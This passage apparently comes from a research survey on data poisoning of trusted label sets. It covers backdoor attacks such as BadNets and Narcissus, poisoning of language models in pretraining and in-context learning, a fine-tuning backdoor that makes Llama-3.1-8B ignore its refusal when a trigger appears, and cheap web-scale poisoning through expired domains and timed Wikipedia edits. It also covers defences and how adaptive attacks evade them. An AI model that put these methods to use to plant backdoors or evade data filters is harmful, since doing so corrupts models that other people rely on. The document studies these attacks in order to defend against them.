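where $y_l$ holds the known labels, coded as +1 or −1, and $y_u$ the inferred ones. The entry $K_{ij}$ measures the influence of known label $j$ on unlabelled input $i$. Flipping label $j$ from +1 to −1 lowers every inferred value by $2K_{ij}$. The most damaging labels to flip are therefore those that many inputs depend on, with no other labelled example nearby to contradict them.

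Liu and colleagues tested this on a two-class MNIST task with 50,000 training images, of which 50 had labels. Flipping two well-chosen labels raised the error to around 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

An attacker does not need full knowledge to find such labels. In *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2020) ranked labelled examples by an estimate of their direct influence. Their attacker had the inputs and the known labels, but did not know the true labels of the other inputs or which propagation algorithm the developer used. On average, the attack raised error rates by 50 per cent more than Liu and colleagues' attack did. Influence was also uneven, so correcting the most influential third of the poisoned labels halved the damage.

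Reweighting should be harder to attack than label propagation because it starts with weak labels that may be mostly right. But Zhang and colleagues' similarity method also scores a weak label by adding up its similarities to trusted examples, so an attacker could probably rank trusted labels much as they would when attacking label propagation.

### Correct labels on altered inputs

Changing an example's input can do more harm than changing its label. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024) tested this on in-context learning, in which a language model infers a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With one prompt template, accuracy was 92.5 per cent with clean examples and 84.7 per cent with random label errors. When an attacker altered the wording of the examples, accuracy fell to between 17.9 and 30.6 per cent,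 depending on the kind of alteration. The model was then wrong most of the time, whereas guessing between the two answers would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

Some of these alterations were easy to see, such as a string of irrelevant words at the end of a review. Synonyms and changed characters were subtler.

Some methods that learn from a few examples are less fragile. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (2022) describes an attack on Simple CNAPS, an image classifier that adapts to new classes from a small labelled set. The attack worked only when it poisoned a high proportion of that set. The paper suggests that this may be because the classifier combines all its examples into one representation, so the poisoned examples have to shift that whole representation.

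### One poisoned image in a hundred

The best-known figures on poisoned trusted sets come from Zeng and colleagues. They tested the reweighting method Meta-Weight-Net and four backdoor defences that use a small clean set for other purposes. The attack was BadNets, which adds a fixed pattern to some training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses.

| Defence and its purpose | Poisoned images in the trusted set | Measure | Result with a clean set | Result with a poisoned set |
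|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector: find poisoned training images | 1 of 100 | Share of poisoned images found (%) | 99.95 | 3.11 |
| MNTD: find networks that contain a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 | AUC (%; guessing gives 50) | 99.92 | 62.78 |
| Neural Cleanse: remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success afterwards (%) | 18.83 | 62.67 |
| I-BAU: remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success afterwards (%) | 12.58 | 81.82 |

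Without any defence, the backdoor that Neural Cleanse and I-BAU were meant to remove worked 97.4 per cent of the time. I-BAU with eight poisoned images therefore left most of the attack intact.

Zeng and colleagues explain only why I-BAU is more sensitive than Neural Cleanse. Both methods add a trigger to some of the trusted images and retrain the network on them with their correct labels, to remove the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images, so a few poisoned images that reinforce that link can more easily outweigh them.

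The other two results probably have different causes. Frequency Detector learns to separate clean images from artificially altered ones by their frequency patterns. BadNets adds the same pattern every time, so one poisoned image in the clean group may be enough to teach the detector that the pattern is normal. This would explain why it found only 3 per cent of the poisoned images when random deletion would find half. MNTD learns from a collection of reference networks, some clean and some with backdoors. If the supposedly clean networks train on poisoned images, they may acquire the backdoor too, making the two groups harder to tell apart.

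A defence that averages over many trusted examples should be less sensitive to a single poisoned one. Alex and colleagues' own defence, BaDLoss, needs 250 clean examples. It records how the loss on each training example changes during training, measures that record's average distance from the 50 most similar clean records, and discards the 40 per cent of training examples that are furthest away. One poisoned example among the 250 would lower that average by only about 2 per cent for other examples with the same trigger, which would seldom prevent them from being discarded. Alex and colleagues did not test this.

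Zeng and colleagues say in their abstract that the performance of all five defences deteriorates dramatically with less than 1 per cent poisoned points. Their results support this only for I-BAU, which they tested at 0.8 per cent; they tested the other four at between 1 and 20 per cent. They report one level of contamination for each defence, so the results don't show the level at which each starts to fail or allow a fair ranking. But these were ordinary poisoned images that had slipped into the trusted set, and an attacker who selected them for maximum harm might need fewer.

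### Why a trigger needs so few examples

To reverse the labels on a topic, the attacker has to outweigh the correct trusted labels for it. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so no correct labels counter the attacker's. A single poisoned example can therefore be the only trusted evidence about how to label inputs with the trigger.

In reweighting with cross-entropy, the imbalance grows during training because correct trusted labels lose influence once the model is confident. Suppose a two-class model assigns probability 0.99 to the correct label on each of 99 clean trusted examples, and 0.01 to the attacker's label on one example with a trigger. If all the inputs are the same length, the poisoned example contributes at least as much to $G$ as the other 99 combined. It raises the weight of any weak example with the same trigger and the attacker's label.

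The attacker would normally have to put such examples in the weak data as well. But Ren and colleagues suggest adding the trusted set to the training data to make fuller use of it. A poisoned trusted example would then be in both sets, and because the gradients of the two copies align, the trusted copy could raise the weight of the training copy. How well this would work in practice has not been tested.

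Experiments on language models support the idea that a trigger needs a certain number of examples, almost regardless of how much clean data surrounds them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

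In fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse a harmful request unless the request contained a trigger. Changing the amount of clean data had little effect on the attack's success.

The figure of 250 does not carry over to trusted sets, because these attackers poisoned the models' training data rather than a trusted set used to weight it. The experiments still cast doubt on purity as a measure of safety against backdoors. Making a trusted set ten times larger with the same number of poisoned examples makes it purer, but may add no evidence against the trigger.

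The result covers only simple backdoors, and further training on clean text weakened the one that Souly and colleagues followed over time. Poisoning that harms a model's general performance may also behave differently. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how poisoned text affects a language model's performance on clean text, and found that the model's sensitivity depends on its size and how far training has progressed.

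### A server that trusts a hundred examples

Federated learning offers a close parallel to reweighting. Many clients, such as phones, train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a server, which combines them. Some clients may be malicious. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small trusted set, called the root dataset. In each round, the server trains on this set to get its own update $g_0$ and gives client $k$, whose update is $g_k$, the trust score

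$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_k^\top g_0}{\lVert g_k\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right).$$

It then rescales each client's update to the length of $g_0$ and averages the updates, weighted by their scores. This is nearly the same rule as Ren and colleagues', except that it weights clients instead of examples.

With a clean root dataset of fewer than 100 trusted examples, the method resisted attacks designed specifically against it when 40 to 60 per cent of the clients were malicious. The security of the whole system then depends on those examples. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be robust if someone poisons them, which could happen through an insider or data from the internet. They recommend that the company have its own employees produce the set, but they did not test the method with a poisoned one.

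They did test a lopsided set, in which all the labels were correct but one class supplied too many of the examples. The table gives the test error on CIFAR-10, where an even split would take 10 per cent of the examples from each class.

| Share of the root dataset from one class | Error, no malicious clients (%) | Error, attack designed against FLTrust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 20 |
| 40% | 18 | 27 |
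| 60% | 21 | 68 |
| 80% | 90 | 90 |

Guessing would give an error of 90 per cent. When 80 per cent of the trusted examples came from one class, training failed even though every client was honest and every trusted label was right, so controlling which examples enter the trusted set can be enough to do harm.

The damage can also stay hidden until an attack begins. On one version of MNIST with the same 80 per cent imbalance, the error was 5 per cent without malicious clients and 90 per cent under the attack, so a developer who tested only accuracy without an attack would have seen nothing wrong. An imbalance this large is easy to find by counting labels, but an attacker who favoured unusual examples within each class would be harder to catch.

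*XFED* (2026) reports the same pattern on a dataset of shopping records, where a more lopsided root dataset lowered accuracy and made attacks more effective. Researchers still usually assume the root dataset is clean. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), for example, the server keeps 1,000 images from an earlier training stage, which the paper assumes was clean.

Altering three labels on one topic should achieve much less here than against free weights, because a single score for a whole update gives the attacker little control over any one topic. Suppose 20 unrelated topics contribute equally to every update, and a fifth of the clients reverse one topic while training honestly on the others. Flipping three of the server's five labels on that topic lowers an honest client's score from 1 to 0.96 and raises a malicious client's from 0.90 to 0.98. The honest majority still moves the model in the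 right direction on that topic.

### How poison could get in

Published attacks often assume that the adversary can change the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this is realistic in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. When a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a dataset of captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of the images in each of ten datasets. Datasets that copy Wikipedia do so on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, and the edit will stay in the dataset even if moderators undo it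 on Wikipedia minutes later.

Those percentages are small, but a few poisoned examples were enough to defeat the defences above. If a developer draws 1,000 trusted images at random from the most exposed of the ten datasets, about eight will come from addresses that the attacker could have bought. That many poisoned images undermined I-BAU. With the least exposed dataset, the chance of drawing at least one such image is about 18 per cent.

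Careful labelling does not prevent this attack if the developer stores the trusted set as web addresses and labels, because the attacker can replace an image after an expert has labelled it correctly. If the experts work from a saved copy, the attacker has to change the image before the copy is saved, and in a way the experts will not notice.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which compare a digital fingerprint of each downloaded image with one taken when the maintainer first collected it. These checks detect an image that was replaced later, but not one that was already poisoned, nor a wrong label from a dishonest annotator. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less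 than that of attacks through the web.

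## Can a trusted set be checked before it is trusted?

The obvious check is to have people look at every example. Zeng and colleagues measured how well this works by hiding poisoned images in datasets and paying professional annotators to find them. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and altered 100 images in each, using a different attack for each dataset. They recruited 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies and assigned a different group of three to each dataset. The annotators viewed each image with its label on a web page and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

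| What the attack changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3 |
| Label and input | 10 | 10.8 |
| Input only | 5 | over 86 |

The professional annotators also flagged 9.1 per cent of the clean images. Someone flagging images at random at that rate would miss 91 per cent of the poisoned ones, so the annotators did little better than chance on input-only attacks. In these attacks the label is right and the image is only slightly changed, so there is no mismatch between the two to notice.

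Even the better results would leave enough poisoned images to undermine I-BAU, for which eight in 1,000 were enough. If the attack changed both labels and inputs, and a developer kept only the images that passed, about 11 of the remaining 829 (1.3 per cent) would be poisoned at these rates. If the attack changed only the inputs, more than 9 per cent of the remaining images would be poisoned.

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels across, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of higher resolution to later work. They also report only averages, so we don't know whether the three annotators of a dataset missed the same images. Such overlap would strongly affect whether a second inspector would help.

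### Finding a clean subset automatically

One automatic approach scores each example by how unusual it is and keeps the least unusual ones. Zeng and colleagues tried five such methods, and many did worse than picking images at random. The worst result came against Narcissus, a backdoor attack that adds a faint pattern to images without changing their labels. One method used a network trained on the poisoned data to reconstruct a typical image of each class, then kept the images closest to that image. All 100 images it kept for the attacked class were poisoned, although only a tenth of that class was poisoned. Presumably the network had learned the pattern as the most typical feature of the class.

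Zeng and colleagues propose Meta-Sift, a method that needs no trusted examples. A model trained only on clean data has a high loss on poisoned data, because the poison does not fit what the model has learned. Meta-Sift therefore tries to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other.

Trying every division is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight $v_i$ between 0 (use it for testing) and 1 (use it for training), and solves

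$$\max_v \sum_i (1-v_i)\, f_i(\theta^*(v)), \qquad \theta^*(v) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i v_i f_i(\theta).$$

This is the same nested problem as in reweighting, except that the rejected examples take the place of the trusted set. The formula alone does not determine which part is clean, because a model trained on the poisoned examples would also do badly on the clean ones. Meta-Sift therefore assumes that most examples in every class are clean and keeps most of the data in the training part.

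The algorithm first trains a classifier for one pass over the whole dataset with every weight at 1. In a second pass, it learns the weights with a small network, as in Meta-Weight-Net, but each update raises the loss on the rejected examples instead of lowering the loss on a trusted set. Stopping after this second pass keeps most weights high, which enforces the majority assumption in practice.

In the main experiments, Meta-Sift runs this process with five different random seeds to get five pairs of classifier and weight network. Each pair then scores its own copy of the dataset, with the images randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred. A clean image should get a high weight under most of these alterations, while a poisoned image's weight is more likely to vary. The algorithm averages the five weights for each image and keeps the images with the highest averages in each class.

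On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues selected 1,000 images under each of twelve attack settings, with three runs per setting, and found no poison in any selection. They got the same result on traffic signs, faces and three subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The result also held on CIFAR-10 when they raised the share of poison to 40 per cent. When Meta-Sift selected a trusted set from noisily labelled CIFAR-10 images, Meta-Weight-Net did about as well with that set as with a separate clean one.

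The claim of 100 per cent precision applies only to small selections. Under the Narcissus attack on the traffic signs, the selection became less pure beyond about 2,000 images, or 5 per cent of the data. Meta-Sift also failed when half the data were poisoned, selecting between 24 and 63 per cent as many poisoned images as random choice would have.

That failure matters for weak supervision because a weak supervisor can be wrong on most examples of some topic. A model trained on such data learns the wrong answer, so the correct labels have high loss and Meta-Sift would tend to reject them. Meta-Sift also tends to select images that are easy to classify after cropping and blurring. A trusted set built this way may contain few hard cases, which are usually the ones that most need correcting.

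### Attackers who know about the filter

Zeng and colleagues also tested attackers who know how Meta-Sift works. One attack added noise to each poisoned image until a model trained on clean data predicted the image's assigned label, which reduced the average loss on these images from 5.1 to 0.0015. Another added noise to raise the weights that five already trained pairs of networks gave the poisoned images. Those networks then selected only poisoned images for the attacked class. But when the researchers ran Meta-Sift afresh on the altered data, it again selected 1,000 clean images under either attack.

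The Narcissus result is weaker evidence than it seems because the noise had ruined the attack itself, cutting its success rate from 100 per cent to 6 per cent in one case and 10 per cent in the other. The disguised version of BadNets is a fairer test because it still worked about 90 per cent of the time. Neither attack was designed to account for how the networks would change when retrained on the altered images, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack could do so.

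De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) argue in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* that poison cannot be both harmless-looking and effective. They study attacks that slightly alter training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image. To work, the altered images must resemble the chosen image's class inside the network, whatever they look like to a person. The defence compares each image's internal statistics, at several depths of a pretrained network, with the average for every class, and deletes the image if the closest class is not its labelled class. The poisoned images it missed would not have affected the model anyway. But the averages include the poisoned images, so this method also needs each class to be mostly clean.

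Newer methods do not always select perfectly clean data either. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) introduces another way for developers who start from a pretrained network to select clean data. Its selections were entirely clean in 212 of 225 scenarios, some of which used adaptive attacks, and included at least one poisoned example in the other 13.

### Using known poison as well as known clean examples

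Most defences discard any poisoned examples that a careful inspection finds, but *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to search a large training set for examples that resemble known poison more than known clean data. In its main CIFAR-10 experiments, it starts from 22 verified images, of which 20 are clean (two from each of the ten classes) and two are poisoned.

A classifier trained on 22 images would overfit, so the method fits no parameters to them. It first trains a network on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together. The network then stays fixed. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between training image $i$ and verified image $j$, and let $q_j$ be 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The estimated probability that image $i$ is poisoned is

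$$\hat q_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, q_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

and the method deletes the image if this is at least one half. The constant $\tau$, which it also learns from CIFAR-100, sets how strongly the closest matches dominate.

Suppose an image is equally similar to both verified poisons, and less similar, by the same amount, to all 20 clean images. The clean images outnumber the poisons ten to one, so the method deletes the image only if $\tau$ times the gap in similarity is at least $\log 10$, or 2.3. With $\tau = 13$, the value that Han and colleagues report for their chosen feature size, a gap of 0.18 is enough. (Another table in the paper gives 3.5 for what seems to be the same setting, which would require a gap of 0.66.)

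The tests covered three attacks that use no trigger, at three strengths each, with 20 poisoned datasets per setting. Each dataset contained 500 poisoned images among 50,000. In every setting, the method found at least 480 of them on average and deleted between 1.5 and 2.0 per cent of the data. Between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean. After the deletions, the attacks succeeded in at most 5 per cent of trials, compared with 15 to 100 per cent without a defence.

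Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 5.1 points. The deletions probably weren't the main cause, because in the same setting accuracy fell just as much with a competing defence that deleted only about 200 images.

Han and colleagues also tried Meta-Sift as a filter, deleting the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. This removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images. The result is consistent with Meta-Sift's perfect selections, because a ranking can have only clean images at the top and still leave most of the poisoned ones in the middle. Meta-Sift may be able to supply a small trusted set, but it is not a reliable way to clean the rest of the data.

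The new method was less effective against backdoors:

| Backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 | Success without a defence (%) | Success after cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91 | 13 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90 | 27 |
| Wicked-SIG | 94 | 34 |
| Wicked-Blended | 94 | 46 |

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. The attack's success rate fell from 30 to 10 per cent, but that is a drop from six successes in 20 trials to two.

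The results also depended on which clean examples the developer verified. When Han and colleagues drew these examples without balancing the classes, the method needed about five verified poisoned images to find most of the rest, and it deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

Finding even two poisoned images may be hard. If 1 per cent of the images are poisoned, an infallible inspector would have to check about 200 random images to find two. An inspector with the detection rate of Zeng and colleagues' annotators for input-only attacks would have to check about 1,400 and would raise some 130 false alarms. The method therefore depends on a forensic examination far better than visual inspection, or on an earlier incident that exposed some of the poison.

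Han and colleagues assume that the verified clean images are clean and did not test what happens when some are not. The formula suggests that if all poisoned images are about equally similar to each other and the clean ones are too different to count, one poisoned image wrongly marked clean would lower $\hat q_i$ for other poisoned images from nearly 1 to two thirds. Two such mistakes would lower it to just under one half, and the method would then keep the poisoned images. They also did not test adaptive attacks. An attacker could make the poisoned images differ more from one another, so that two known examples reveal little about the rest, though each image might then do less harm.

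### How much can a few correct examples settle?

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies the case where most of the data may be bad. A share $\alpha$ of the data comes from the distribution of interest, and the rest can be anything, including data chosen by an adversary. If $\alpha$ is one half, the bad half can be a copy of the good half, shifted some distance away. No algorithm can then determine which half is real, however much data it has.

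An algorithm can, however, return both answers. Bad data that closely resemble the good data can distort the answer only slightly, while very different bad data form separate groups. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues prove that an algorithm can return a list of roughly $1/\alpha$ candidates, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of good data, with at least one candidate close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. If $\alpha$ is at least 0.51, one candidate is enough, which is why methods that assume a clean majority don't need trusted data.

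When the list of candidate models produced from the large dataset has more than one entry, a small verified set can rule out the wrong ones. The number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Suppose there are ten candidates, and each of the nine wrong ones gives the wrong answer on half of all inputs. A wrong model agrees with all ten of ten random verified labels about once in 1,000 times, so the chance that any of the nine does is below 1 per cent.

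Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, give an example where one verified label is enough to determine all the others. Suppose the untrusted data establish that the items are either all true or all false. A single verified item then settles which. If that label is wrong, every answer is wrong, and more untrusted data cannot help.

Random errors are less serious if the developer has enough verified labels and picks the candidate that agrees with the most labels. By the earlier formula for noisy trusted labels, using about 1.6 times as many labels offsets a 10 per cent error rate. An adversary can do more damage by altering only the labels on which the leading candidates disagree.

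Meister and Valiant also show how small the reliable share of the data can be when it comes from many people. Each worker answers yes or no about $r$ randomly chosen items, and a share $\alpha$ of the workers is reliable, with an independent error rate of at most $p$ per item. The rest may collude. Recovery of nearly all the answers is possible, with a constant number of verified ones, if

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

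If each worker judges ten items and reliable workers make no errors, it is enough for more than one worker in 1,024 to be reliable. If reliable workers get 10 per cent of items wrong, about one in 357 must be reliable. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns, so if reliable workers make up more than 1/1,024 of those who judged the same ten items, the correct pattern is more common than it would be if all patterns were equally frequent. The algorithm can therefore exclude every pattern rarer than that, and a small verified set can separate the few overall solutions that remain.

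The number of workers has to exceed $n^r$ for $n$ items with $r$ answers each, so 1,000 items with ten answers each would need more than $10^{30}$ people. The result shows what information the data can contain, but it is not a practical way to collect labels.

These theorems also rely on conditions that weak supervision may not meet. Charikar and colleagues require the good data to be a fair sample of the distribution of interest. If a weak supervisor is right only on easy inputs, its correct labels are not such a sample, and the list may contain no model that is right on hard inputs. Testing the candidates against verified labels could then rule out all of them but would not produce a better one. The general results cover only convex losses, and Charikar and colleagues note that their bound is too loose to be useful for a simple linear classification problem.

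The list can also be inaccurate. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, so the answer chosen with trusted data had a large error. How best to combine trusted and untrusted data in this setting was still an open question.

### Labelling everything twice

A simpler protection is to have two people label each trusted example separately and keep only the examples they agree on. Suppose each person gets 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent. They then agree on 82 per cent of the examples, and only 1.2 per cent of the agreed labels are wrong.

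The benefit depends almost entirely on that independence. If half of each person's errors come from a misleading guideline that both follow, 5.8 per cent of the agreed labels are wrong. Checking for agreement cannot catch errors on questions where all the experts give the same wrong answer.

Discarding examples that annotators disagree on leaves a set that is easier than the original, since people disagree most on hard examples. It also lets a dishonest annotator remove a topic from the trusted set by giving wrong answers on it, so that those examples are discarded. Sending disagreements to a third person avoids both problems but takes more expert time.

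Having two annotators check each image offers little protection when only the inputs have been altered. If they missed images independently, at the rates in Zeng and colleagues' study, both would miss about 74 per cent of images with changed inputs only, compared with 1.2 per cent of those with changed labels and inputs.

### Holding back a second trusted set

A developer can also have a separate team re-label a random sample of the trusted set. In the earlier example, the set has 100 answers, five on each of 20 topics, and an attacker has flipped three labels on one topic. Re-labelling 20 answers has a 49 per cent chance of including at least one of the three, and re-labelling 50 has an 88 per cent chance. A small audit can therefore easily miss an attack that reverses a whole topic.

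The developer can also test the model on a second trusted set that isn't used to set the weights. If this set also has five answers per topic, a model that has learned the wrong answer on one topic will get all five of that topic's answers wrong. The developer has to look at the results by topic to notice this, because the drop in overall accuracy is small.

A second trusted set is a useful check only if it is labeled by different annotators and stored where someone who can edit the first set cannot alter it. Even then, it does not reveal a backdoor unless some of its inputs contain the trigger. Repeatedly using it to choose between models also brings back the risk of overfitting.

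### Taking a median of several trusted gradients

The protections described so far try to find bad labels before training. Robust aggregation instead limits how much a few bad labels can change the trusted gradient $G$. The developer divides the trusted set into groups, computes a gradient from each, and takes the median of each component rather than the average. Nobody appears to have tested this for reweighting, but the earlier example shows what to expect.

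This example splits the 100 answers into five groups of 20, each with one answer on every topic. It again assumes that topics share no features and that the model is undecided. The table gives the strength of the trusted signal for one topic. A value of 1 is the strength with no errors, and a negative value means the signal favours wrong labels.

| Wrong labels on the topic, of five | Average | Median |
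|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −1 |

Using the median instead of the average removes the effect of one or two wrong labels. If three are wrong, they form a majority, and the median reverses the signal at full strength, whereas the average would reverse it only weakly. An attacker who can flip three chosen labels therefore does more damage when the median is used.

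The median helps more once the model is confident, because one wrong label in five can then reverse the average under cross-entropy, while the median still follows the four correct labels. The median also blocks a single example with a trigger, because the trigger's features are absent from the other four groups and the median for those features is therefore zero.

However, it treats rare but genuine inputs the same way. If only two of the five groups contain a rare kind of input, the median for its features is also zero, and the trusted set has no influence on them. A developer can avoid this by spreading every kind of input over most of the groups, but that requires several trusted labels for each kind and knowing the kinds in advance. In a real network, where different inputs share features, wrong or tampered labels would keep some influence, and rare genuine inputs would not lose all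 of theirs.

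## Have these failures been tested in language models trained on weak labels?

These failures have been tested only indirectly in language models. Most of the experiments described so far used image classifiers. Researchers working with language models have tried smaller trusted sets and trusted sets from a different kind of task, but they have not deliberately added wrong labels to the trusted set in any of the papers discussed here. Conclusions about errors therefore rest on labels that happened to be wrong and on how each method uses its labels.

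### Predicting when the weak supervisor is right

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses trusted labels to train a predictor of whether a weak supervisor's answer is right. The supervisor, a small language model, answers questions that have trusted labels, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong. A small network learns to predict that mark from the supervisor's last-layer activations at the end of its answer. The network scores the supervisor's answers to unlabelled questions, and the strong model trains on the highest-scoring ones. The selection is fixed before the strong model starts training, so repeated weight updates can't gradually fit it to the trusted examples, although the predictor can still overfit them.

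The trusted set in these experiments was often large. For general-knowledge questions, the predictor learned from about 100,000 labelled questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, while the strong model trained on at most 2,000 weak labels per target benchmark. Uzunoğlu and colleagues argue that this setup is realistic because labels are plentiful for well-studied tasks and scarce for others.

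They also shrank the trusted set in tests on chess puzzles and measured the predictor's AUC, which here is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. The last column of the table is calculated rather than measured. It assumes that the supervisor is right 30 per cent of the time, that the developer keeps the top-scoring tenth of its answers, and that the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread.

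| Trusted puzzles | AUC | Wrong answers among those kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 50,000 | 0.96 | 1.5 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues consider 1,000 examples enough for a usable predictor. But they did not train strong models with the weaker predictors, so the loss in final accuracy is unknown.

A predictor trained on chess was almost useless on multiple-choice questions, with an AUC of 0.56. One trained on MMLU averaged 0.92 on five other multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 0.82 from training on those benchmarks' own labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute this mainly to MMLU's size. Another possible explanation is overlap, because the training file distributed with MMLU, with about 100,000 questions, includes some from older benchmarks such as ARC and OpenBookQA. If the predictor trained on that file, it had already seen marked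 answers to some of the questions it was scoring. With one supervisor, the AUC was at least 0.997 on ARC and OpenBookQA but only 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. The average for SciQ and SocialIQA alone is 0.81, which does not suggest that a larger trusted set from elsewhere beats a smaller one from the target task.

A different problem arose when Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a predictor on MATH, a set of competition problems, and applied it to the harder Omni-MATH. With the smallest Qwen3 supervisor in this test, 57 per cent of the selected problems came from the easiest difficulty band, which holds only 12 per cent of the dataset. About 69 per cent of the selected answers were right, but only about ten were right among the 51 selected problems rated 4 or harder. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that simply filtering out wrong labels can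 lower the quality of the remaining questions and weaken the model on hard ones.

The chess labels also contained some natural errors. Each puzzle lists one best move, and the researchers marked any other move wrong. The predictor trusted some of these other moves, and a chess engine often rated them above the listed move. Replacing the trusted moves with the listed ones changed 4.7 per cent of the strong models' training labels and lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points across four model sizes. The predictor had learned from labels of the same kind, so it apparently tolerated some right answers marked as wrong. The experiment does not show how many such errors it could tolerate, or what effect wrong answers marked as right would have.

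### Deciding when to ignore the weak label

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train an extra output of the strong model to predict whether the model's own answers are right. They train it on the model's answers to school science questions from the ARC dataset, marked using the dataset's correct labels. On a target question, the model trains on its own answer if the predicted chance of being right is above 0.8. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

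The table shows how much of the accuracy depends on using the ARC labels in this way.

| Version | SciQ (%) | BoolQ (%) | CosmosQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on weak labels | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Adjusted weak labels, no ARC labels | 89.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| Training on ARC labels too, but rejecting no weak labels | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Full method | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

The full method scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher than the version that trained on ARC without rejecting weak labels. Errors in ARC that merely made the selection uninformative would therefore probably lower scores only slightly on these tasks. Errors that biased the model toward its own wrong answers could lower them more.

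Replacing ARC with another labelled dataset changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points on SciQ and 0.4 on BoolQ. The predictor transferred much less well to harder tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its AUC was 0.69 when trained on GSM8K and 0.48 when trained on ARC, slightly worse than guessing. Lang and colleagues did not report results for a strong model trained on GSM8K with the full method, so their accuracy results cover only tasks to which the predictor transferred fairly well. They did not vary the number or correctness of the ARC labels.

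### What mislabels would do to these predictors

Suppose a question has $C$ possible answers and the model being judged is right with probability $p$. Let a share $e$ of the trusted labels be wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other answers and independent of the model's mistakes. The trusted label then agrees with the model's answer with probability

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)\frac{e}{C-1}.$$

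This rises with $p$ as long as $e$ is below $(C-1)/C$, or 75 per cent with four options. Random errors therefore lower the scores but don't change the ranking, given enough trusted examples. This resembles the symmetric-loss result for image classifiers. A method that keeps a fixed number of top-scoring labels, like that of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, should be fairly robust to such errors.

A fixed threshold is more sensitive. Lang and colleagues turn their questions into yes-or-no judgements, so $C$ is 2 and $p'$ can never exceed $1-e$. With 20 per cent random errors, a well-calibrated predictor would never give a probability above 0.8, so the method would always use the weak labels. With 10 per cent, it would accept the model's own answer only where $p$ is above 0.875.

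Shared errors do more damage under both rules. If the weak supervisor is right on 60 per cent of a topic and the trusted labels repeat all its mistakes, every answer counts as right, so the topic scores 1 and ranks above one where the supervisor really is right 90 per cent of the time. In Lang and colleagues' method, the errors to worry about are those the trusted labels share with the strong model, because the model would then train on its own mistakes.

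### Can noisy preference labels replace clean ones?

Qu and colleagues' theory of reweighting in preference training assumes that, for a given pair of answers, whether the pair enters the trusted set does not depend on which answer is truly better. It also assumes that every pair has some chance of entering both the trusted set and the training set. The true preferences for a given pair then follow the same distribution in both sets.

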